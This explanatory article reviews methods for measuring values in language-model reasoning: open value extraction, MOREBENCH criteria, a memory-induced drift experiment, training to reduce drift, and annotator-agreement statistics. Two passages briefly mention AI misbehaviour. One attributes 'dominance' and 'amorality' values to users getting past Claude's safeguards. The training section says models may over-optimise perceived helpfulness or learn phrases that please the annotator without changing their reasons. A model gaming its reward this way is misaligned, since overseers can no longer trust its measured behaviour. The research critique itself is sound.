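To extract the values, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and describe every value in one to four words of its choice. This produced 3,307 different names. Software then grouped names with similar meanings, and another Claude model named and described the groups. Repeating the process gave 266 groups, then 26, and finally five, after which the researchers edited the names and descriptions by hand. The five top-level groups and their shares of all the values expressed are:

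| Group | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality and getting things done |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Knowledge, logic and careful thinking |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, ethical treatment and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, authenticity and psychological wellbeing |

The researchers chose the number five in advance, so it isn't evidence that Claude's values naturally fall into five kinds.

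An open vocabulary can pick up values that a fixed list would miss. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. The method also found rare values that someone listing an assistant's values in advance might well have left out, such as "dominance" and "amorality", which Anthropic, Claude's developer, had tried to train against. Anthropic thinks these mostly came from users who had found ways around Claude's safeguards.

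The paper reports that human reviewers approved the extracted values in 98.8% of cases, or 79 of the 80 conversations that six reviewers checked. The reviewers considered which values they would have named, then judged whether Claude's list covered them and whether its reasoning inferred too much or too little. The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the sample is small and a reviewer who sees a sensible list is likely to accept it, even if another list would have been just as sensible. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't test whether reviewers agreed with one another. In their summary of the study, they also warn that Claude may have been biased toward finding values close to its own principles, such as being helpful.

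The labels describe Claude's side of a whole conversation rather than individual reasoning steps, so they don't show where in the reasoning a value appeared or whether it supported a particular option. The vocabulary could still be useful for labelling steps, but researchers would first need to separate task values such as "professionalism" and "thoroughness" from the rest.

### Criteria written for each question

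The criteria in *MOREBENCH* specify what good reasoning about a particular dilemma should include or avoid, rather than which conclusion is correct. For the question about the friend, a criterion might be "Considers how the jokes affect the people they are about". A model can meet this criterion whether it recommends speaking up or keeping quiet.

The project recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy to write its 23,018 criteria. They wrote at least 20 per dilemma, each meant to test a single point, and a second expert reviewed every set. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A language model decides whether the trace meets each criterion, and the weights are combined into a score. Only a trace that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones gets the maximum score.

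Long traces have an advantage under this system because they have more chances to meet a criterion. In several model families, the smallest or middle-sized model scored highest, possibly because small models write out more of their reasoning. *MOREBENCH* therefore also reports a length-adjusted score, on which the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

As the opening section described, the models did much worse on logical process than on avoiding harm. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that such disappointing scores partly reflect the criteria used. They had models write criteria for dilemmas, as the experts had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, criteria written by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts' criteria contained. When the same models answered the dilemmas, they scored only 68% to 72%. The models could apparently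 identify many considerations that they left out of their answers, which is reasonable, since a good answer doesn't have to mention everything.

Zhu and Lazar found that the experts had omitted points too, with 5,748 appearing only in the models' criteria and 2,542 only in the experts'. But most of the difference comes from advice on how to reason about a dilemma and present it, such as framing it evenly or linking the argument to the conclusion. For points about consequences, harm or benefit, the numbers were almost equal, at 878 and 917. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' extra points may not count as substantive moral considerations.

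Wording also affected how often answers met a criterion. When an expert's criterion and a model's criterion made nearly the same point, answers met the expert's version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4% of the time. The experts' versions tended to add demands, such as asking that something be both "suitable and humane". Under the instructions for *MOREBENCH*, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that many criteria broke this rule. After a second model reviewed its proposals, Zhu and Lazar replaced 44% of the 11,450 criteria they examined. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

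This shows that the scores depend heavily on wording, but not that the new criteria are better. A more general criterion is usually easier to meet, so some increase was likely. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Both may reason well about these dilemmas, or the criteria may no longer distinguish good reasoning from worse. The comparison of written criteria raises a similar doubt, since Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, covered more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar also scored open-ended answers, whereas the main results of *MOREBENCH* concern thinking traces. Their reanalysis is a good reason to distrust a low score on the original criteria, but weaker evidence that models reason well.

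Criteria have a different limitation for measuring values. They can be very specific about one question, but they don't provide labels that carry over to the next. A criterion about the friend's jokes doesn't apply to whether to break a patient's confidentiality. Building a profile across many questions would require sorting the criteria into shared categories. Zhu and Lazar did this for the points that only one side had made, with categories such as "duties, rights, or autonomy". Sorting them this way brings back the problem of choosing a list.

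### Fine and coarse lists

Suppose a user knows that a friend is about to lose her job and asks whether to tell her. One reasoning step says "Telling her now would spare her a worse shock later", and another says "Telling her now would give her time to look for other work." None of the researchers labelled these sentences, but their definitions suggest the following labels:

| Label set | "...spare her a worse shock later" | "...give her time to look for other work" |
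|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten values | Benevolence | Benevolence, or perhaps security |
| Five factors from Ye and colleagues | Social responsibility | Social responsibility |
| Five ethical theories | Mostly act utilitarianism | Mostly act utilitarianism |
| 16 rationales from Samway and colleagues | Other | Other |
| Open names, as used by Saffron Huang and colleagues | "Emotional wellbeing" | "Financial security" |
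| Criteria in the style of *MOREBENCH* | Considers whether waiting would make the news more painful | Considers whether she needs time to find work |

The two sentences give different reasons, but only the open names and the criteria clearly distinguish them. With the five factors or the ethical theories as labels, a model could switch from one reason to the other without changing its profile.

The "Other" labels have a different cause. Both sentences are plainly about consequences, but the list's consequentialist rationales all concern whose life to save. A list of 16 written for different questions can therefore be less informative than a list of five.

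With a finer list, several names can fit the same sentence. "Emotional wellbeing", "compassion" and "harm prevention" would all be reasonable names for the first sentence. If an annotator uses one name today and another tomorrow, the values seem to have changed when only the name has. Grouping the names afterwards doesn't always help, because names for the same sentence can fall into different groups. Going by the descriptions of the five top-level groups, "emotional wellbeing" belongs with personal values, "harm prevention" with protective values and "compassion" probably with social values.

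Fine-grained labels also need a lot of data. Three quarters of the names found by Saffron Huang and colleagues each occurred in fewer than 0.04% of conversations, or about 120 out of 308,210. In a study of a few hundred traces, most of these names would never appear, and the rest would be too rare to compare. With a handful of categories, each one gets enough steps to compare, and annotators have fewer borderline cases to decide. Fang and colleagues are closer to this approach, with eleven categories.

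One compromise is to label steps finely and report the results at several levels, as the hierarchy in *Values in the Wild* allows. Researchers can then use the broad groups to judge whether a change is large enough to matter, and the fine labels to see what it consists of. They have to fix the grouping before comparing conditions, since otherwise they could choose the one that gives the most striking result. They also have to decide which distinctions to keep, such as those between "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy", which all appeared in Claude's conversations. Combining these shows how often autonomy comes up overall, but not whose autonomy is at stake.

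The questions are the best guide to how fine a list should be. The list should at least separate the reasons that favour different options, so a study of the friend and his jokes needs different labels for honesty and loyalty. Researchers can check this on a small sample of traces before they settle on a list. If a coarse list shows no change between two conditions, it is worth relabelling some traces with a finer list before concluding that the model's reasons stayed the same.

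## Comparing a model with itself under changed conditions

Nobody can list the values that a trace about the friend and his offensive jokes ought to invoke. But researchers can ask a model the original question, ask it again with something changed, and compare the two value sequences. The unchanged trace serves as a baseline, showing which values the model invokes on this question without interference, though not which values are correct.

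Because each question serves as its own baseline, differences between questions cancel out. Safety will come up far more often in a model's reasoning about keeping relatives away from a newborn in flu season than in its reasoning about splitting the rent. If researchers added a remark about the user to one of these questions and compared the result with the other, they would mostly measure the effect of the topic rather than the remark.

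If the baseline trace is careless, moving away from it may be an improvement, but the drift would be just as large as if the model had moved away from a thoughtful one.

Fairness research uses the same kind of comparison. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) puts a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" directly before a request for advice and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. Eight versions of the sentence vary the user's age, gender and nationality, so the experiment compares one identity with another. Fang and colleagues instead compare a user who states an identity with one who gives no information, which makes their results harder to interpret.

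### Noise floor and controls

Suppose a model answers the question about the jokes twice. The first value sequence is preventing harm, friendship, friendship, and the second is friendship, preventing harm, friendship. The drift between them isn't zero, even though the conditions are the same. The average drift over many such repeats is the noise floor, which also includes any inconsistency in the annotator. A drift of 0.24 between two conditions would be striking if repeated runs differed by 0.05, but not if they differed by 0.23.

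The noise floor has to be measured on the model under test, because some models are much more consistent than others. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured it for verdicts by having four models judge each of 2,939 Reddit posts three times. The posts came from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1's verdict varied across the three runs on 3.9% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3's on 13.4%.

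How researchers calculate the floor also matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made small edits to the posts, such as removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail. These edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which the researchers treat as largely noise because the average floor was 8.3%. But a post counts towards the floor if any of three runs disagrees, whereas each edited post is run once and compared with the most common of the three original verdicts. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. If a post has two plausible verdicts, a fourth unedited run would differ from the majority only one third to two thirds as often as the first three runs disagree. A comparable floor would therefore be roughly 3% to 6%, so the small edits probably did have some effect.

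Researchers also need controls to check the measure. A *negative control* is a change that should leave drift at the noise floor. If drift rises anyway, the measure is responding to something irrelevant. A *positive control* is a change that should clearly raise drift, so it tests whether the measure can detect a difference.

### How the memory experiment worked

Fang and colleagues took their questions from seven public collections covering careers, ethics, finance, law, medicine and everyday life. A language model first applied four criteria. The question had to require weighing options, have no verifiable answer, make sense on its own and not depend on who was asking. Three people then checked the remaining questions. The main set has 422 questions on which all three agreed, and a larger set of 1,061 needed only two to agree. (The appendix describes checks on 329 items that led to the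 removal of 92 questions, so it isn't clear how the researchers arrived at 422.)

In one of the human checks, annotators read descriptions of two people who differed in a single respect and said whether the two would give the same answer to the question. In the education pair, one was a tenured professor with an Ivy League doctorate, and the other had started at a community college and now taught part-time at several. This test is slightly odd, because two people can hold the same opinion and still need different advice.

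The researchers then placed different kinds of text before each question:

| Text before the question | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Noise floor | The question alone |
| A prefix without content | Negative control | A space, a line break, "Uh," |
| A user attribute | The effect under study | "I am a student." "I use a wheelchair." "I have many tattoos." |
| A major life event | Positive control | Several sentences about the user's divorce, illness or job loss |

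The attributes fall into ten categories: gender, trans status, sexual orientation, age, occupation, appearance, disability, education, physical traits and socioeconomic status. Each category has four to 17 sentences. The life events also fall into ten categories, drawn from research on experiences that change people's values and decisions.

Four models answered the questions: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B. A fifth, Qwen3-235B, labelled all the traces. The researchers measured drift with two distances that run from 0 to 1. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lines up two value sequences and counts the labels that don't match. The sequence recurrence index (SRI) also accounts for how much the two value profiles differ.

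Every question appears in every condition, and the statistical analysis has to account for this. Some questions produce varied traces whatever comes before them, so 20 traces on one question are less informative than 20 traces on different questions. Fang and colleagues used a linear mixed-effects model, which estimates an average drift for each condition and a separate adjustment for each question. The adjustment keeps a question's usual variability from being mistaken for an effect of the remark.

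They express the size of an effect as a standardised difference, *d*:

*d* = (average drift with the remark − average drift in the reference condition) ÷ standard deviation of drift in the reference condition

A *d* of 0.5 means that the remark raises average drift by half a standard deviation relative to the content-free prefixes. The paper also reports a similar statistic, Cohen's *d*, computed relative to the unprefixed question. Its main range, 0.35 to 0.98, appears to refer to this second statistic.

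The researchers used a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the effects were. They drew a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated *d*. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Each draw keeps all the traces for a question together, since those traces aren't independent. The intervals show how much the results might vary with different questions, but not with different sentences about the user.

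### What the experiment found

The controls behaved broadly as intended on the two models for which the paper reports both. The figures are increases over each model's noise floor:

| Text before the question | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DTW | Claude Sonnet 4.6, SRI | Qwen3-4B, DTW | Qwen3-4B, SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free prefix | +11.3% | +9.5% | +2.0% | +1.4% |
| Major life event | +77.8% | +51.1% | +23.2% | +17.8% |

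The increases were statistically significant for all of the life events but none of the prefixes. User attributes fell between the two, raising DTW by about 30% to 50% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The prefixes' effects aren't significant but could still be real, and all four are above zero. If the 11.3% on Claude is real, just having a prefix before the question would account for more than a third of the weakest attribute effect on that model, but not all of it, since the attributes differ significantly from the prefixes on every model.

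Every category of attribute raised drift above the noise floor on all four models. The effects fall within these ranges:

| Model | Smallest *d* | Largest *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.35 | 0.49 |

By this measure Qwen3-4B is about as sensitive as Claude, although life events raised its drift by only about a third as much in percentage terms. The two scales differ because *d* divides the shift by the usual spread, so a small shift can produce a large *d* in a model whose drift usually varies little.

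Trans status and disability were usually among the three categories with the most drift, while age and education tended to be in the lower half. But in each model, the category with the least drift had at least 70% as much as the category with the most, so most of the drift occurs whichever kind of fact the user mentions. *SYMBOLICDRIFT*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, reports a similar pattern for 13 categories, with drift 20% to 80% above each model's noise floor.

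### Other explanations for the drift

The negative controls, such as "Uh," or a space, contain no information for the model to reason about. When the model responds differently to "I use a wheelchair", the experiment can't distinguish a response to the user's disability from a response to any irrelevant sentence. A better control would be a sentence that has meaning but no bearing on the question, such as "My car is blue".

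If mentioning the blue car caused as much drift as mentioning the wheelchair, the models would be easy to distract. That would still be a fault in an assistant with a memory, but it wouldn't show that the assistant reasons differently for disabled users. Some attributes in the experiment are close to this control. "I have a visible birthmark" and "I have a distinctive nose" have little to do with most requests for advice, yet physical traits caused more drift than most categories on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-4B. Age and education, which an adviser might have better reasons to consider, tended to cause less. This looks more like distraction than adaptation to the user, although a remark about one's body may make a conversation feel more personal than a remark about a car.

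There is some evidence that adding an irrelevant sentence affects a model's output. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a morally irrelevant sentence to stories, such as "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season". This changed 8.1% of verdicts, which is probably above a comparable noise floor but much less than the 24.3% changed by retelling the story from another point of view. However, the study measured verdicts, and its added sentences described the scene rather than the user. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested irrelevant facts about the role a model is told to play, such as a name or a favourite colour, and found that they often made models, even the largest, worse at tasks. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the drop at up to 30 percentage points.

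A condition that gives the model no information about the user's preferences also takes some thought to design. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses two versions in different experiments. One tells the model that no specific information about the user's preferences is available, and the other leaves that statement out. The first keeps a sentence where the information would go, but it also draws attention to the missing preferences.

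Fang and colleagues could partly address the problem by comparing attributes with one another in the data they already have. "I am tall" and "I am short" have the same form and almost the same length, so any difference between their value profiles above the noise floor would have to come from the information about the user. Drift from the baseline can't show this because it has no direction. "I am wealthy" and "I am poor" might produce equal drift whether they shifted the model towards different values or the same ones.

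Length is another possible explanation. The life events run to several sentences, most attributes take up one short line and the prefixes are a few characters at most, so the three effects are in the order one would expect if drift simply increased with the amount of text. Length may also affect the ranking of attributes. All six sentences about age are very short, but two of the four about trans status add a definition. One explains that being transgender means having a gender identity different from one's sex assigned at birth.

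*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates length from content. Before the test, the model receives a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, or word fragments, that mixes personal conversation with discussion of science and technology. The personal part makes up about half of the tokens in one condition and about a tenth in another. The researchers vary the stored user profile separately. A smaller version of this design could be used for the life events, comparing the account of a divorce with an equally long account of how the user's dishwasher works.

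Another reason the life events are a weak positive control is that a model need not invoke different values when someone who has been ill or bereaved asks about an unrelated matter, even if the experience changed that person's values. The large drift shows that the measure responds to something, but that may not be values. A more convincing test would be to tell the model to put safety first and check whether safety labels become more common.

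Wording can also matter. The life events are in the third person ("The user was diagnosed with..."), whereas the attributes are in the first. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares different cues for the same demographic attribute across 14.8 million requests for advice. Their effects overlapped only partly, in part because each cue has its own linguistic features. Fang and colleagues use several sentences per category, which helps, but all are explicit self-descriptions. A result for "age" is based only on six sentences such as "I am a teenager."

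The position of the remark may also matter. Fang and colleagues put it directly before the question, to imitate an assistant that retrieves a stored fact. Other designs put the user's profile in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their instructions to the system prompt without changing the wording, 22.5% of verdicts on the unedited posts changed.

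Part of the drift could come from the annotator instead of the model. When the user includes a personal remark, the trace often repeats it, as in "Considering the user's statement about having a distinctive nose, the response should be respectful". *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes answers in which a model mentions the user's occupation or emotional state but leaves the substance largely unchanged. An annotator who sees "As a wheelchair user" at the start of an otherwise identical step might choose a different label. Researchers could test this by pasting the remark into the baseline steps and labelling them again, since any drift would then come entirely from the annotator.

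This can't explain every case, because in the earlier example about the neighbour's adopted children, all three labels changed even though none of the steps written before training mentioned the user's looks.

Fang and colleagues report that the two distances, DTW and SRI, rank 14 conditions almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.985 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.937 on Qwen3-4B. They treat this as evidence of validity, but it shows only that the result doesn't depend on the choice of formula. Both distances use the same labels from the same annotator, so if the annotator mislabels steps that mention a disability, both distances will rise.

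Evidence that doesn't depend on value labels would be more useful. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tests whether stored traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness affect how a model uses software tools when those traits don't apply, and finds such effects across seven models and 105 scenarios. This makes it more plausible that memory influences models where it shouldn't, though a user's impatience is a more obvious reason to act differently than a birthmark is.

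### When a change is appropriate

An assistant with a memory is supposed to use it, so a shift in the values it invokes can be a sign that the memory is working. For example, if a user who has said "I am financially unstable" asks whether to choose a career they love or one that pays well, a good adviser would probably give more weight to security than usual.

Fang and colleagues try to exclude such cases with a second human check. Three annotators judged whether the remark in each pairing was irrelevant to the question, and the researchers removed the 13% of pairings that failed. One removed pairing combined the remark about having a distinctive nose with a question about fair access to beauty products. Another combined the remark about being conventionally attractive with the question of how to spend one's time if a machine took over one's job but the salary continued. It's hard to see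 why looks matter more to that question than to the one about the neighbour's children, which the paper pairs with a remark about looks as an example of unwanted drift.

The instructions define a remark as irrelevant if "a correct answer can be provided without using any persona information". By this definition, a remark can count as irrelevant even if it would improve the answer. For example, one can give decent career advice without knowing that the user is short of money, but knowing it would make the advice better. The check is most convincing for remarks that could rarely improve an answer, like the one about the nose. For remarks about disability, income or age, some of the drift may be an adjustment that a thoughtful person would also make.

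The researchers call the attributes that drift most "auditable risk signals rather than direct evidence of harm". This is a sensible use of the measure, since an auditor can use it to decide which traces to read first. The researchers also report that answers often remained plausible but that human raters found them less helpful and more distracted. If so, the drift isn't entirely harmless, though a sentence about a blue car might also have made the answers worse.

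### Training a model to drift less

Fang and colleagues also trained three small models with two methods to try to reduce drift. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. The better response had to be very helpful, undistracted by the remark and explicit that the remark was irrelevant. Some versions added ordinary preference data from a collection called Tulu. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Responses scored higher for staying close to a target value sequence and for correctly using the tags that mark steps and answers.

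All the trained versions had lower drift than the original models (DTW, where lower means less drift):

| Model | Before training | GRPO with DTW | GRPO with DTW and SRI | DPO | DPO with Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.242 | 0.229 | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.204 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.249 | 0.215 | 0.229 | 0.247 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.309 | 0.261 | 0.186 | 0.224 | 0.223 |

Neither method was best for all three. The effects on other abilities were also mixed. Gemma improved at school mathematics under every version, but Phi got worse at it under GRPO.

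These are raw distances, and the noise floor was not remeasured for each trained model. Training often makes a model's responses more uniform. If the traces vary less from run to run, drift will fall even if the model is as sensitive to the user's remarks as before. To rule this out, the researchers would have to measure drift between repeated runs of each trained model, subtract that noise floor from the raw distance, and compare the result with the same figure from before training.

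Much of the reduction may also come from tidier formatting. When the researchers removed the reward for correct tags, GRPO lowered Qwen's drift by only 0.003 to 0.007, compared with 0.013 to 0.018 when they included it. They conclude that the format reward contributes materially to the reduction. But some of the measured drift may reflect inconsistent formatting rather than different values, because a model that divides its reasoning inconsistently produces sequences of different lengths, and the distances count this as a difference. The paper doesn't report training with the format reward alone, which would show how much that reward lowers drift by itself.

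The DPO results suggest the same thing. Before training, the researchers had a stronger model rewrite both responses in each pair in a uniform format. Training on the rewritten pairs instead of the originals lowered drift by 0.100 for Gemma and 0.090 for Phi. By subtraction, both models would have drifted more after training on the original pairs than without any training.

GRPO also brings back a kind of answer key, because the researchers reward each response by comparing it with a target sequence. To produce the target, Qwen3-235B selects one of the untrained model's answers that it judges to be helpful and well reasoned, then labels its steps. The same target applies to every response to that question, so training treats one set of values as correct, rather than just as a record of what the untrained model did. The moral philosophy experts discussed earlier wrote equally good traces for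 opposite conclusions. If one of those traces supplied the target, a model that reasoned like the other could lose reward for it.

The model that sets the target also labels the responses, both during training and in the final evaluation. A trained model could therefore learn to use phrases that this annotator associates with the right category, without changing its reasons. A simple test would be to label the final traces with a different model.

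Human ratings are the only check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. Annotators judged whether the remark had influenced the reasoning in each response. After DPO, the share of responses they judged free of its influence rose for all three models, by 3.3 to 12.3 percentage points. After GRPO, it rose by 13.3 points for Gemma and 2.0 for Qwen but fell by 15.4 points for Phi, even though both versions of GRPO had lowered Phi's measured drift. Measured drift can miss the remark's influence, as in the adoption example, where the labels matched the baseline but the steps below them were based on the user's looks.

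Human and model ratings of helpfulness also diverged. On a scale from 0 to 4, a model acting as judge rated Gemma 0.45 or 1.07 points higher after GRPO, depending on the reward, while human raters scored it 0.12 points lower. Fang and colleagues suggest that GRPO can over-optimise for perceived helpfulness and leave models less able to resist distraction. Phi's drift measure also conflicted with human judgments, improving even though people saw the user's remark influence the reasoning more often.

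## Whether annotators agree

One model, Qwen3-235B, assigned every value label in the memory experiment. If another annotator had labelled the same steps differently, the drift results might have changed. The labels have no answer key, so researchers usually test their reliability by having two or more annotators label the same steps and measuring how often they agree.

### Correcting for chance

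The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of steps to which two annotators give the same label. It makes annotators look more reliable than they are when one label is very common. Two people who each gave the label "Cultural respect and tradition" to a random 80% of steps would agree on nearly two thirds of them.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

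Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the share of steps to which the first annotator gives a label by the share to which the second does, then adding up these products for all labels. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators choose from 11 categories and agree on 78% of steps. Both use each category equally often, and the categories other than the most common one are all equally rare. Kappa then depends heavily on how common the most common category is:

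| Share of labels in the most common category | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (all 11 equally common) | 9% | 0.76 |
| 60% | 38% | 0.65 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.38 |

In the 60% case, chance agreement is 0.6² + 10 × 0.04² = 0.376, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.376) ÷ (1 − 0.376), or about 0.65.

The low kappa in the last row reflects a real problem. Each annotator assigns one of the rarer categories to 20 of 100 steps. If they agree on 78 steps overall, they can agree on a rarer category in at most 9. The second annotator therefore confirms less than half of the rarer values that the first reports. This matters for value profiles because a change between conditions may consist mostly of rarer values appearing or disappearing.

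Kappas from different studies aren't strictly comparable, because the same two annotators, working equally carefully, could score 0.65 on a varied set of questions and 0.38 on a uniform one. It helps to report raw agreement, kappa and the share of each label together.

*Fleiss's kappa* extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each step, it computes the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two annotators choose privacy and a third chooses respect, one of the three pairs agrees. The method then averages these shares over all steps and corrects for chance using the pooled labels.

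*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

It can handle steps that some annotators skipped and can weight disagreements, for example by how far apart two values lie on Schwartz's circle.

### Rewriting the labels until models agreed

Fang and colleagues took their categories from the hierarchy in *Values in the Wild*. With the original definitions, their annotator models agreed on fewer than half of the steps, so they had a language model rewrite the definitions over 78 rounds. In each round, three models labelled 100 sampled traces. When two of the models agreed on less than 70% of labels, a language model received a pair of definitions that the annotators had confused and the disputed steps. It was instructed to make the definitions mutually exclusive by adding distinctive keywords and making the criteria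 as quantifiable as possible, while keeping the core meaning.

The researchers then tested the result on reasoning steps from 500 questions. Agreement between models rose sharply:

| Pair of annotators | Original definitions | Rewritten definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.2% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B Safeguard | 47.7% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B Safeguard | 38.6% | 75.0% |

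They also had each model label the same steps twice, and once more with definitions reworded to mean the same thing:

| Annotator | Same definitions twice | Reworded definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B Safeguard | 81.8% | 79.7% |

Average agreement between models is 77.4%, based on the three figures in the paper's first table, and no pair reaches 80%. The main text cites the same table but gives the average as "over 83%". The closest average in the appendix is 84.1%, but it compares each model with itself when the definitions are reworded.

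These are all raw percentages, not corrected for chance agreement. The correction is especially important when comparing definitions before and after rewriting. If the new definitions moved most steps into one broad category, raw agreement would rise even if the models had become no better at telling values apart. With raw agreement of 77.4%, kappa, which corrects for chance, could be about 0.75 if the labels are evenly spread, but below 0.4 if one category takes 80% of them. The researchers could easily calculate kappa from the labels they already have.

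Some of the disagreement between models is random. Fang and colleagues ran the repeated labelling at a *temperature* of 1, which leaves a fair amount of randomness in a model's output, and Claude changed its label on 12.5% of steps. If two models differed only through this randomness, they would agree about as often as each agrees with itself. When every run uses the same settings, the expected agreement between two models can't exceed the square root of the product of their self-agreement rates. For Qwen and Claude, this limit is √(0.914 × 0.875), or 89.4%, but they agreed on only 79.8% of steps. The other two pairs also fell about nine or ten points short of their limits. The models therefore apply the definitions differently, and repeated runs wouldn't remove the difference.

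A lower temperature makes an annotator more consistent but doesn't make its labels better. In a pilot study by Fan Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini labelled the final step of each trace three times at a temperature of 0.1. It gave the same answer all three times for 95% to 97% of traces, so taking a majority vote changes little.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

If two annotators make mistakes independently, they will rarely make the same one, so frequent agreement suggests that both are usually right. Suppose the two are equally accurate and each spreads its mistakes evenly over the ten wrong categories. Agreement of 78% would then mean that each is right about 88% of the time.

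Language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because their developers train them on much of the same web text, and sometimes on text that other models wrote. Suppose two models are both right on 48% of steps, give the same wrong label to 30%, and disagree on the remaining 22%, where each is right half the time. They agree on 78% of steps, but each is right on only 59%. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the models' mistakes are independent or shared.

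The way Fang and colleagues rewrote their definitions may have encouraged shared mistakes. A language model examined the disagreements and proposed changes, and the researchers judged progress by agreement. Any wording that led all three models to the same label would have counted as an improvement, even if a person would have chosen a different label. The researchers say the most important change was replacing abstract phrases such as "social harmony" with triggers such as particular action verbs. Models can spot these consistently, but that doesn't show that the triggers still pick out the values in the category names.

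It's also unclear from the account of the final test whether its 500 questions were separate from those used to rewrite the definitions. If they overlapped, the definitions may fit those questions better than they would fit new ones.

The test with reworded definitions is even harder to interpret. One of the supposedly equivalent definitions describes "social values" as guidance that adapts to circumstances outside the user's control, which has little to do with the original definition. If the models received that definition and still gave the same label to 80% to 89% of steps, they may have relied mainly on the category names.

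Agreement can also come from giving two measures the same input. Fan Huang and colleagues calculated a consistency score for each trace from its theory labels, then compared it with a model's rating of the trace's coherence. The two correlated at 0.96. But the model had been given the theory label of every step and told to give low ratings to traces that switch theories, and the consistency score follows nearly the same rule. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation isn't independent validation.

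### Checks by people

Human annotators may share fewer of a model's mistakes than another model would, so even a small human check can be more informative than a large comparison between models. Its value depends on what the annotators see. In the *DRIFTLENS* check, one of the researchers approved 95 of 100 labels by Qwen. The researcher saw the step, the assigned category and its definition, and judged whether the category accurately captured the step's primary value. As with the reviewers of *Values in the Wild*, seeing the model's answer first may have made approval more likely. In *blind labelling*, the annotator sees only the step and the list of categories, and chooses a category before it is compared with the model's label.

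The agreement between models suggests that the reviewer approved labels too easily. If each step had exactly one right label and Qwen found it 95% of the time, Claude could be right on at most about 85% of steps, since the two models agree on only 79.8%. Claude may be that much worse, but the reviewer might also have approved many of its labels on the steps where the models differed. To find out, Fang and colleagues could show a reviewer one of the two labels at random for each of those steps, without saying which model chose it. The approval rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 100 labels, with a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 98%.

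Fan Huang and colleagues used three annotators, all graduate research assistants who had studied some moral philosophy or ethics. Each divided 100 points among the five ethical theories for 30 steps, as the model annotator had done. The researchers compared the human and model scores using *cosine similarity*, which treats each set of five scores as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

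cosine = (sum of the products of matching scores) ÷ (length of the first arrow × length of the second)

The length of an arrow is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The average cosine was 0.859, which looks high. But the scores are never negative, so even unrelated divisions of 100 points produce a fairly high cosine. Suppose the model gives the five theories 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 points. The top score of 35 is typical, since it is the median in the study. The next table shows how various human answers would compare, with the ordinary correlation between the scores alongside:

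| Human's division of points | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 35, 25, 20, 12, 8 (identical) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25, 35, 20, 12, 8 (top two swapped) | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 (no preference) | 0.90 | undefined |
| 60, 40, 0, 0, 0 (only the model's top two) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 8, 12, 20, 25, 35 (order reversed) | 0.63 | −0.96 |

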